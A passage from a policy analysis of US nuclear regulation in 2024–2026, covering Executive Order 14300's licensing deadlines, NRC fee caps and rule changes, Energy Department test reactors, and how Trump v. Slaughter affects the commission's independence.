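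The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 lowered the hourly fee for companies applying to build advanced reactors. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing and regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Fifty years after the split, Congress was asking the regulators to consider what society loses when they prevent reactors, though it did not give them back the job of promoting reactors. The NRC adopted its new mission statement in early 2025, a few months before the President gave it his own instructions.

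## Licensing deadlines by executive order, 2025–2026

From 2019, Congress made the NRC publish review schedules, but the agency could easily miss its deadlines because it only had to report the worst delays. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and at most 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running. He also told the agency to rewrite nearly all of its rules by 23 November 2026.

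### Trump's diagnosis

In the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump accused the NRC of making "a fundamental error" by trying to insulate Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the harm this caution did to the country. He meant dependence on foreign rivals for energy, and pollution from the power stations that run when nobody builds reactors. The pollution is a real harm, and an agency that reviews one reactor at a time has little reason to consider it. But Trump did not estimate either harm, or the risks he thought the NRC had guarded against too carefully, so the order does not show that the caution did more harm than good.

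Trump also complained that the NRC had not been "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", a job Congress had deliberately taken away from the regulators in 1974. The order's operative clauses are milder. They require the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and its staff to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security in licensing decisions. This goes beyond the ADVANCE Act, which Trump quoted in support and which told the NRC only not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

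The staff probably could not use those benefits to justify approving a particular reactor. The 1987 ruling on the backfit rule had kept costs out of decisions about adequate protection, and Trump told the agency to carry out his order "consistent with applicable law". The benefits can properly affect how quickly the staff work and how strict the NRC makes rules that go beyond adequate protection, but they can't justify approving a plant that falls short of that standard.

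Trump wanted nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. That would take the equivalent of twelve new one-gigawatt reactors every year for 25 years. The country had finished only three reactors in the previous decade.

### The deadlines and the other instructions

Trump set the two deadlines as maximums and told the NRC to adopt shorter ones where it could. The agency could pause a deadline only for "applicant failure". Vogtle's licence, the fastest in the NRC's previous round of applications, had taken 3.9 years.

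The deadline is for a decision, so the NRC could meet it by refusing an application. But Trump also required a process that a "reasonably diligent applicant" could get through successfully in the time allowed. A diligent company can still have an unsafe design, or one so new that nobody has done the experiments needed to settle whether it is safe. If the staff still could not tell in the eighteenth month whether a design was safe, they would have to refuse the application, approve it with conditions (as the AEC did with Fermi 1) or miss the deadline.

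Several other clauses dealt with problems from the NRC's past. The agency had to set strict thresholds for requiring design changes once construction had started, create a fast route to approval for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, and find a way to license small reactors in large numbers. It also had to streamline public hearings, lighten inspection and security requirements, and consider longer terms for renewed licences.

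Trump told the NRC to do all this while reorganising and cutting staff, in consultation with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his cost-cutting programme. The offices that licensed new reactors could still grow. At least 20 officials would write the new rules. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the outside experts who review reactor applications, had to shrink to the legal minimum and concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" questions.

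### Is any dose of radiation safe?

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose adds some risk. Gofman and Tamplin's estimates relied on this assumption. At their disputed rate of one cancer per 2,000 person-rem, 2,000 people who each received 1 rem would suffer one extra cancer, and so would 2 million people who each received a thousandth of a rem. If doses below some threshold did no harm, the second group might suffer no extra cancers.

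The NRC's standard of "as low as reasonably achievable" follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation carries some risk. Doses below the legal limit are therefore not assumed to be safe, and a plant must reduce them further when it can do so at reasonable cost. If there were a safe threshold, money spent reducing doses below it would be wasted.

According to the order, the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people from doses smaller than those they receive from nature. That result is irrational only if the model is wrong, because under the model an extra dose adds the same risk however much natural radiation a person already receives. Trump's complaint about the standard is stronger, because "reasonably" sets no clear point at which a company can stop spending.

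On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the standard from its rules and rely on numerical limits, multi-year exposure caps, and reporting thresholds. Officials said decades of experience showed that the standard had made plants excessively cautious at very low doses, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. They said the existing dose limits would stay. The proposal would therefore matter most for plants that already keep doses far below those limits, because they would no longer have a general duty to do so.

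### Who pays when a review runs over

Trump wanted the NRC to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) set the caps, which took effect on 1 October 2026. It raised the normal rate from $318 to $337 an hour and the reduced rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors from $148 to $154.

A company that wants a combined licence for a design the NRC has never approved now pays at most $30,145,000, or $14,590,000 if it qualifies for the reduced hourly rate. The caps differ by $15,555,000 and the hourly rates by $183, which implies that the NRC allowed 85,000 staff hours for the review and $1.5 million for contractors. The agency expects an employee to do 1,481 hours of such work a year, so 85,000 hours would be about 38 people working on the application for 18 months.

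Suppose the review takes 100,000 hours instead, and the company pays the normal rate. The full cost would be $35.2 million, with $33.7 million for staff and $1.5 million for contractors. The company would pay $30,145,000, leaving the $5,055,000 cost of the extra 15,000 hours unpaid. The NRC has promised not to recover that money from the applicant, or from other licensees through annual charges. Federal taxpayers would presumably pay it, because Congress requires the agency to recover its budget from fees only as far as practicable.

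The NRC can raise the cap only for applicant failure, meaning a problem within the control of a diligent applicant that the NRC did not cause and that leads to substantial delay or significantly more work. If such a problem caused the extra 15,000 hours, the company could have to pay the $5,055,000. A company's request to pause the review would count as applicant failure, but a government shutdown would not.

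The caps do more to protect applicants than to penalize the NRC. Congress sets the agency's budget, so an overrun would not directly reduce its funding, though its managers would have to explain it. Some commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap and that applicants would delay. The NRC replied that the caps would push its staff to find the important safety issues early. Both effects are possible, and the hard case will be an engineer who finds a new problem when nearly all the hours have been used.

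Industry commenters also wanted the cap to cover work from the day a company applied, but it covers only the hours the NRC spends after accepting a complete application for review. The NRC also left the 12-month and 18-month deadlines to a later rule, so in effect it introduced the penalty for missing the deadlines before the deadlines themselves.

### A new licensing route and a 553-page proposal

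In March 2026, the NRC finished Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. Under Part 53, the designer of any type of reactor can decide which accidents the plant must withstand by estimating how likely and how serious each one is. Those choices determine which equipment has to meet the strictest requirements.

The NRC (2026) listed Part 53 among the achievements of the order's first year. But Congress had asked for the rule in 2019, before the order, and the NRC finished it about 21 months ahead of the deadline Congress had set. The order may have sped up the last stage.

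The most ambitious proposal under the order came on 1 July 2026. Its 553 pages combined 17 sets of changes to how companies site, build, modify, run and close reactors. One change would stop the NRC from altering a certified design just to make plants more standardised. Another would let owners depart from some details of a certified design without asking for an exemption. The NRC found that the rules had required approval for some changes at the Vogtle plant that may not have mattered to safety.

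These are sensible answers to complaints about changes during construction, but they would probably have saved Vogtle only a modest amount, since the Department of Energy blamed that project's delays mostly on construction problems. The proposal also defines "credible" accidents more narrowly, to focus safety reviews on realistic risks. This could affect safety more than the paperwork changes, because a plant doesn't need the same protection against accidents its regulator considers not credible.

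A separate proposal would simplify the review of microreactors, which can be small enough to build in a factory and move by lorry. To qualify, a reactor could hold no more than 10 tonnes of fuel, and its designer would have to show that an accident would expose people at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem.

### Reusing test data

On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with analyses and test results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Defense Department (which Trump has renamed the Department of War). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reproduces the agency's description of the rule as the first major change to its reactor rules finalised under the order.

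Trump had asked for more than this, wanting the NRC to look only at the new risks a commercial plant would create and not revisit risks the other departments had already dealt with. Under the final rule, applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and point out any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the one they want to build. The NRC said the rule does not allow it to skip its own independent review. Its staff therefore have better evidence to start from, but the other departments' conclusions do not bind them.

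According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, supporters such as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission called the traditional route slow and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies were among the critics. Opponents warned that some of the data might be classified, and that the Energy and Defense departments accept risks and use containment practices that differ from those for commercial plants.

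The objection about classified data is the strongest of these objections, because outsiders could not check the data, just as they could not check the ACRS's private report on Fermi 1. The NRC responded to the worry about lower standards by adding a subsection confirming that the rule leaves them unchanged. But the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, so the NRC may again have to judge evidence from a promoter of the technology, as the AEC's regulators did.

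Some companies will soon have such evidence. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five firms to build and run microreactors at military bases, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports.

### Three tracks for contested hearings

The NRC published its rule on contested hearings, in which outside parties challenge an application before a licensing board, on 3 November 2026. It applies to cases the NRC announces on or after 3 December. The National Law Review (2026) calls it the most significant change to the agency's hearing procedures since 2004. Under the rule, the NRC assigns most cases to one of three tracks.

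- Standard proceedings usually accompany an 18-month review. They cover construction permits, operating licences and combined licences for designs the NRC has not already approved, as well as some uranium enrichment plants.
- Focused proceedings usually accompany a 12-month review, such as a licence renewal, an amendment or a permit for a site.
- Expedited proceedings cover the narrowest cases, such as small increases in a plant's power.

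The NRC expects a standard or focused case to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and an expedited case to take less than six. Each case has a target date for finishing the hearing. After that date, some schedules speed up, and anyone with a new objection must meet the much harder test for reopening a closed record. Boards can extend the deadlines for ruling on hearing requests and objections only in extraordinary circumstances.

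After public comment, the NRC dropped two proposals. One would have restricted representation by people who are not lawyers. The other would have made challengers argue the merits of an objection before the board decided whether to hear it. Both would have hurt local groups more than utilities, since a small group often cannot afford a lawyer or an expert at the start of a case. The NRC also did not change the rules on who may bring a challenge, though challengers must now name the legal requirement they think an application fails to meet.

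It kept a change to disclosure under which NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and parties need not hand over unpublished drafts or certain internal communications. Leaving out drafts was already common practice, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. But the doubts of the AEC's own engineers did the most damage to the agency's case in the emergency cooling hearings of 1972–73, and the change could keep similar doubts from challengers.

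### A smaller role for the ACRS

On 17 November the NRC published a rule that limits the ACRS to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals or review the agency's safety research every three years. It will also lose the power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission wanted to give the committee a stronger version of that power.

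The law allows the committee up to 15 members, and the rule sets a minimum of seven. The committee had nine over the past year, so the new minimum saves nothing by itself. The NRC expects the whole rule to save about $390,000 a year, roughly 0.04 per cent of its budget, so saving money is a poor reason for the rule and saving time is a better one. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, a former NRC inspector, said the rule would direct the committee's expertise to "novel and safety-significant issues". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the rule in a statement reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

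Some of the cuts to the committee's work matter more than others. The ACRS matters most when a design is new, and the commissioners can still ask it for a particular review. Losing the research review seems harder to justify, because outside experts are useful for noticing problems that nobody has thought to ask them about.

### What was final by 23 November

In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Trump's first deadline, for the proposals, had been 23 February, and nearly all of them came later. In March the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 20 April for the reactor licensing proposal and 30 April for the radiation proposal, but neither appeared in the Federal Register until mid-July.

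The table shows where the main rules stood on the day of the deadline. The 2027 dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the advocacy group last updated on 1 September.

| Rule | Final version |
|---|---|
| Minor changes to hearing procedure | November 2025 |
| Expiry dates for outdated rules | January 2026 |
| Freedom of information requests | March 2026 |
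| Aircraft impact assessments | April 2026 |
| Mandatory hearings | April 2026 |
| Fee caps | June 2026 |
| Reuse of test data | October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | November 2026 |
| Role of the ACRS | November 2026, in force from February 2027 unless serious objections arrive |
| Plant security | Planned for January 2027 |
| Microreactors | Planned for January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Planned for February 2027 |
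| Radiation protection | Planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing (553 pages) | Planned for February 2027 |

Another nine or so rules, mostly on radioactive materials and waste, were due by the end of March 2027. On 23 November itself, the NRC published guidance on reusing test data, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), but applicants do not have to follow it.

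The NRC had therefore finished most of the rules about procedure and fees, but not those that set how safe a reactor must be. Trump did not get his "wholesale revision" within 18 months. In May, Nieh conceded in Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) that some rules would be late, citing the number of public comments and the extra White House review. By September he expected the work to continue "well into next year", as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*.

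The delay is unsurprising, because the NRC usually completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years on each, and in May 2026 it was working on 33 at once. Nieh denied that the NRC was rushing and said that much of the technical work had been under way for more than a decade. That is plausible for Part 53, but the public had only about six weeks to comment on the 553-page proposal. Delaying rules that may last for decades by a few months seems worthwhile if the NRC uses the time to deal with objections.

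### Faster reviews

The NRC's recent reviews are its best evidence for the new approach. It renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, the fastest renewal it has ever completed. In the order's first year, it renewed the licences of 18 reactors for another 20 years each.

The NRC gained some of that speed on recent renewals by sometimes writing a short environmental assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement, which comes with a draft for public comment and a public meeting. Nieh acknowledged that people who want to comment on the environmental review of a renewal now have to do so through a contested hearing, which requires much more of them than a letter does.

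The NRC also gave TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, a permit to build an advanced reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. Its announcement did not give the length of either review. TerraPower had applied in 2024, before Trump signed the order, and already used an accident-selection method that later became part of Part 53. Palisades returned to operating status by the end of September 2025, about four months after the order, so the NRC must have done much of its work on the restart before then. Neither case is strong evidence of the new rules' effect.

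An enrichment plant near Paducah, Kentucky, is a better test because the NRC accepted its application in August 2025. Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE’s Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026), a reposted news item that quotes the agency, reports that the review took 16 months, two months less than planned and half as long as earlier reviews of commercial enrichment plants. The licence lets the company enrich uranium to 8 per cent, above the level most power reactors use.

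None of these is a completed 18-month review of an application to build and operate a new reactor. The Kemmerer permit covers only construction, and TerraPower will still need an operating licence.

### Fewer people to do the work

The NRC expected to have about 1,582 employees working directly on its programmes in fiscal year 2026, down from 1,703 the year before. It attributed the fall mainly to voluntary departures, including a federal programme that paid people to resign. About 96 of the 121 lost positions were in reactor safety.

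These losses raised the hourly rate that Trump had complained about. More than half of the $337 rate pays for support staff, offices and other overheads, and the NRC now had to spread those costs over fewer hours of direct work. Its total budget still rose by $27 million, partly to pay for work on advanced reactors.

Commissioner Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with "interns and fellows". He warned that staff could take on only so much. The White House nevertheless proposed to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees in fiscal year 2027. Senators at the same hearing worried that an understaffed agency under pressure to move quickly would skip steps.

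Nieh accepted that the NRC needed to attract talent. He was reviewing the pay of technical staff and pointed to the special pay powers of other agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The NRC also opened an Office of Advanced Reactors and moved staff there from less urgent work. Both steps should help with new applications, but they cannot quickly replace engineers who remember why the agency asked a particular question 20 years ago. Standard checklists also help least with new designs.

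Crowell's criticism and Nieh's optimism are partly compatible. A smaller staff can review more applications if each one takes fewer hours, and the NRC says its renewal reviews do. But a smaller staff may lack the experienced people who know which hours the agency can safely cut.

### What faster reviews can show about safety

The Paducah review suggests that some of the NRC's earlier review time was unnecessary. An agency can halve its review time by cutting waste, scrutiny, or both, so the time saved doesn't show which it cut. Both happened with licence renewals, where staff spent fewer hours on each one and the public lost a chance to comment.

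The accident record will not show for a long time whether the risk of reactor damage has risen. The 95 licensed power reactors run for about 142 reactor-years in 18 months. At the NRC's target rate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of a damaged core in that period would be about 1.4 per cent. If weaker oversight doubled the risk, the chance would be about 2.8 per cent. In both cases there would most likely be no accident, and even ten years without one would not settle the question.

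The new reactors can't provide evidence of how the deadlines affect safety until they run, and mistakes in reviewing old reactors can take years to appear. At Davis-Besse, acid had been corroding the reactor's lid for years before anyone inspected it properly.

Inspection findings, faults that builders discover during construction, and questions from the ACRS would give earlier warnings. But the NRC has reduced the staff time it spends inspecting suppliers and evaluating incidents, and is narrowing the ACRS's work. If these sources show fewer problems over the next few years, the reason could be safer plants or less scrutiny. A fair test would compare plants that received the same amount of inspection before and after the changes.

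Nieh has promised that the NRC "will not issue a decision if it's not safe" and will take longer when it needs to. The agency recently extended to June 2027 its review of another enrichment plant, which the French company Orano plans to build in Tennessee. The extension is a small sign that the staff can still take more time, but how much it shows depends on the reason for the delay, since the rules allow more time when the applicant is at fault. It is unclear how free the commissioners are to back the staff when the NRC causes the delay, especially after Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

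## Presidential control of the commission, 2025–2026

Dismissing Hanson was one of several ways President Trump took closer control of the NRC. He also put its draft rules under White House review, sent in his own officials to help rewrite them, and had the Energy Department authorise new reactors that never went before the commission. A year after the dismissal, the Supreme Court endorsed his view that he could fire such officials at will, in a case about a different agency.

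### White House review of draft rules

In February 2025 Trump extended White House review to independent agencies through Executive Order 14215. Stein reports that Trump accused "so-called 'independent regulatory agencies'" of using executive power without enough accountability to the President. Stein reads the order as covering every regulatory decision, but a law firm's summary, National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), says it covers only major ones. The narrower reading seems more likely, because OIRA, the office that conducts the reviews, has usually concentrated on significant rules.

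The NRC now has to send such a rule to OIRA before adopting it, and OIRA coordinates the review with other agencies. These presumably include the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power and sponsors some of the companies that will need NRC licences. The department could already comment publicly on a proposed rule, but the review also lets it object inside the government, where the White House settles disagreements.

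OIRA reviews rules, not individual licences. Stein points out that only the commissioners, not the NRC's staff or the President, can issue a reactor licence. The White House can therefore influence how strict the safety requirements are, but it can't formally decide whether a particular plant meets them.

Trump involved the White House more deeply in the rewrite he ordered in May 2025. He told the NRC to work on it with its DOGE team and OMB, the budget office that includes OIRA, so officials of the same office could help shape the rules and then review them. Seth Cohen, a lawyer who came to the NRC with DOGE, sat on the steering committee for the rewrite, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). He later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. The 1974 split does not forbid such a move, but it was meant to separate the people who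 promote reactors from the people who regulate them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much OIRA has changed the NRC's rules, since commissioners the President chose may agree with his reviewers anyway. The clearest effect so far is delay. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, cited the extra review as one reason some rules would miss the deadline Trump had set.

### Hanson's dismissal and the members who remained

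In June 2025 the White House abruptly dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran until 2029. His seat had for-cause protection, but the Trump administration had concluded that such protections were unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration largely relied on this conclusion when it dismissed dozens of officials from protected posts, so it did not need to accuse them of poor performance.

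One NRC term ends each 30 June, and Trump's own term ends in January 2029. If every member had served a full term, Trump would have had the chance to fill four of the five seats, all but Hanson's. Another seat was due to open at the end of the month in which he dismissed Hanson, so he could have begun to change the commission without dismissing anyone.

By the spring of 2026 Nieh was chairman. David Wright, who had led the agency through its heaviest staff losses, remained a member, and Doug Weaver was the newest. All three defended the changes. Weaver told senators in May that the NRC was not simply trying to do its old work "faster with fewer people". Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, told Congress the same month that the agency was losing its most experienced staff.

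Crowell's testimony is some evidence that Hanson's dismissal did not silence the other members. But a warning about staffing does the White House little harm, and a commissioner who voted to refuse a licence for a reactor the President wanted would take a bigger risk. No commissioner has yet publicly faced that choice.

The President can also put pressure on the staff through the chairman, who supervises them and whom he can replace at any time. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in *Trump v. Slaughter*, pointed to a second method, a 2026 rule that moves "tens of thousands" of additional posts, in both executive and independent agencies, into a category without the usual civil service protection against dismissal. It is unclear how many of these posts are at the NRC.

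The NRC's headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a GAO report that Freedom Bunker summarises. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements, and the NRC let only four people go. A federal hiring freeze slowed recruitment. Freedom Bunker is right that "purge" is the wrong word, but a President can shrink an agency without firing anybody by offering people money to resign and stopping the agency from replacing them. Most of the people the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews, and the GAO thought it too early to say whether faster procedures had made up for the lost staff.

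### The "rubberstamp" remark

The most alarming report of direct pressure, relayed by Stein, is that the official who led DOGE's work at the NRC expected the agency to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department had already approved. Members of Congress, former commissioners and former staff warned that this could politicise safety oversight.

The remark was cruder than Trump's written instructions but fairly close to them. Under Executive Order 14300, NRC engineers were supposed to accept the Energy and Defense Departments' judgement on risks those departments had already dealt with.

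The commissioners kept their independent review in the data-reuse rule, which is evidence against rubber-stamping, at least on paper. But the rule doesn't determine how hard an engineer will question a company whose reactor the Energy Secretary has already celebrated, and it doesn't stop the White House from telling the commissioners what it hopes they will decide. President Truman got his way with the AEC on the hydrogen bomb, and President Eisenhower on the Dixon–Yates contract, without dismissing any commissioners.

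### Reactors without an NRC licence

A President can also reduce the NRC's influence by having another department approve some reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Energy Department can authorise reactors for research, development and demonstration, while the NRC licenses commercial plants. In Executive Order 14301, another of his May 2025 orders on nuclear power, Trump told the department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories. He wanted all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

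The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. The companies pay to design, build, run and dismantle their reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). The five steps for each project are a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review. None of these steps is a public hearing like those the NRC holds.

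Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists seven microreactors that had reached criticality by late November 2026. The Energy Department's pilot programme and its successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, produced five. The other two were experiments at a federal research centre in Nevada.

| Reactor | Developer | Route | First critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada research centre | April–May |
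| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Pilot programme | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Pilot programme | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Launch Pad | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Pilot programme | 4 July |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | Pilot programme | 5 August |
| eVinci (one-fifth scale) | Westinghouse | Nevada research centre | 24 August |

The department announced that it had beaten Trump's goal, saying that four reactors it had authorised were critical by 4 July. On a strict reading it fell short, because at most two of the four were outside the national laboratories. Mark-0 and Aalo-X were both at Idaho National Laboratory (for Aalo-X, see Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). The department may count a company's own reactor on laboratory land as outside the laboratory. Either way, the companies moved quickly. Antares, for example, took less than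 ten months from selection to criticality.

The speed is less impressive as evidence about safety. The Department of Energy (2026) describes Aalo's achievement as a "zero-power" demonstration, in which the reactor makes almost no heat. A chain reaction at that level shows that the designers calculated the physics correctly, but it doesn't test whether the fuel would overheat after shutdown, because it leaves too few radioactive fragments in the fuel. That danger dominated the emergency cooling dispute of the 1970s and melted the core at Three Mile Island. Antares has already taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor that it hopes to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

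Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos reactor, at the Idaho laboratory, should provide a harder test. In October the department approved the reactor's safety analysis, the first in the programme to cover full power. By 19 November it was in its readiness review, and Radiant planned to run it for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Even a successful run would be short compared with the decades that a commercial plant operates.

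The line between test and commercial reactors is also less clear than the law suggests. Last Energy's pilot in Texas uses the full-size core of the 20-megawatt plant the company wants to sell. The NRC rejected Oklo's application for its Aurora reactor in 2022. According to Oklo (2026), the company will use Groves-1 to test capabilities relevant to Aurora, and it announced on 12 November that the department had cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operation. In 1974 Congress required the Energy Department's predecessor to get NRC licences for its own demonstration reactors, including the breeder, so the pilot programme is a partial return to the older arrangement, in which one agency both sponsored reactors and judged their safety.

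Companies still need NRC approval to sell electricity commercially, and sometimes before that. Radiant has applied for a licence to receive and store fuel at a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. On 23 November the NRC found that the work would have no significant environmental impact, but it had not yet granted the licence, The Vanguard USA reports.

Radiant also hopes to supply the Army, which had made only an initial visit to a possible site for three Kaleidos reactors at Fort Benning in Georgia. The company therefore depends on the Energy Department for its test, the Army as a customer and the NRC for its fuel licence. If the President directs all three, a company he favours can expect help from each of them, while one he dislikes has no independent agency to turn to. Gorsuch worried about such combined power in agencies that regulate business generally, but it may matter more in nuclear energy,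 where the government is also an important customer.

### What the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court case began when Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ruled for her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same removal clause of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court suspended the judge's order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump, 6–3.

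Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. No President can carry out the laws without officers, and Roberts reasoned that the President can answer for their actions only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the first Congress, which treated removal as part of the executive power when it created the first departments in 1789, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), where the Court upheld a President's power to fire a postmaster.

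The justices of 1935 had avoided applying *Myers* by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Roberts thought this had never made sense, and noted that in 1988 the Court had called even the FTC's 1935 powers executive "at least to some degree". The modern FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and judges them in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. The Court therefore held that the FTC's removal clause violates the separation of powers. Roberts left open only the possibility that members of a body with no executive power might be protected from removal by the president, and wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

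Slaughter's lawyers argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for decades when it designed agencies. Roberts replied that this reliance was the problem, because Congress had used the decision to take power that belonged to the President, and no branch can acquire another's power by holding it for a long time. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, answered that companies and citizens had also relied on it, expecting some decisions to depend on expertise instead of political favour. She had the stronger point about what Congress intended, and Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also doubted that Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them.

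A footnote in the majority opinion may matter more to the NRC than the argument about reliance. Roberts observed that when the Court has found a limit on removal unconstitutional, it has generally struck out that clause and left the rest of the law in force. If judges treated the NRC's statute this way, the commission would lose the limit on removal that Congress had attached to its authority over reactors, but keep all of that authority, including its wide discretion to decide what "adequate protection" requires.

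Roberts did not define the limits of executive power, and he left open the status of bodies that mainly investigate or provide information and of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court did not say whether a President can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while her case continues. It treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its roots in the First and Second Banks of the United States.

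### What this means for the NRC

The Court struck down the FTC's removal clause but did not rule on the NRC's, which is still in the U.S. Code. Roberts wrote that he was not determining "the fate of officials not before us". Sotomayor warned that, under the majority's reasoning, dozens of commissions would probably become "purely executive agencies", and she named the NRC along with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Chemical Safety Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board.

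The National Law Review goes further and says that the decision covers NRC commissioners "by extension". The courts would probably agree if a commissioner sued today. The NRC writes binding rules, inspects and fines companies, and decides contested cases through its licensing boards, so it does most of the things that led Roberts to consider the FTC executive. It would also struggle to claim the Federal Reserve's exception, since its earliest predecessor dates only from 1946.

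Lawyers have had the same argument about FERC, which regulates electricity and gas markets and has an identical removal clause. In *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond says that no legal doctrine now stops a President from removing FERC's members. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School points out that the Court did not explicitly end the agency's protection, and that the question will stay open until a President fires a member who then sues. Peskoe is right about the law, but Eisen's view is the safer guide for a commissioner deciding how to vote, because the commissioner has to consider what would happen in practice.

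FERC, another protected energy regulator, resisted Trump's efforts during his first term to favour coal power in the markets it oversees. Jody Freeman, also of Harvard, strongly doubts that this would happen again. Eleven former FERC commissioners told the Court that ending the protection could turn their agency into "a politically partisan body", according to Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?* (2026). They are obviously attached to the system they worked in, but FERC's resistance on coal supports their view.

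### The insulation that is left

Several of the barriers around the NRC do not depend on the removal clause.

- The Senate still has to confirm every new member, so a President who empties three seats can't restore the quorum alone.
- Terms still end one at a time, though they no longer give much assurance that a member will serve a full one.
- No more than three members may belong to one party. A President can comply by keeping three members of his own party and leaving the other two seats empty. Only Republicans remained at the FTC after Trump fired its last two Democrats. The National Law Review also thinks it unclear whether courts will still enforce party limits at all.
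- The Atomic Energy Act still requires adequate protection of the public, and still leaves the decision on each licence to the commissioners. The President cannot change either by executive order.
- Opponents can still contest an application before a licensing board, though the November 2026 rule gives them less time. A board has to justify its ruling from the evidence and the law, and "the White House wants this reactor" is neither.
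- Federal courts can still overturn the NRC's decisions, as one overturned its predecessor's environmental rules in the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971. They depend on somebody suing, and a company that got its licence too easily has no reason to.
- Congress still decides how much the NRC can spend, so the White House can only propose cuts to its budget.

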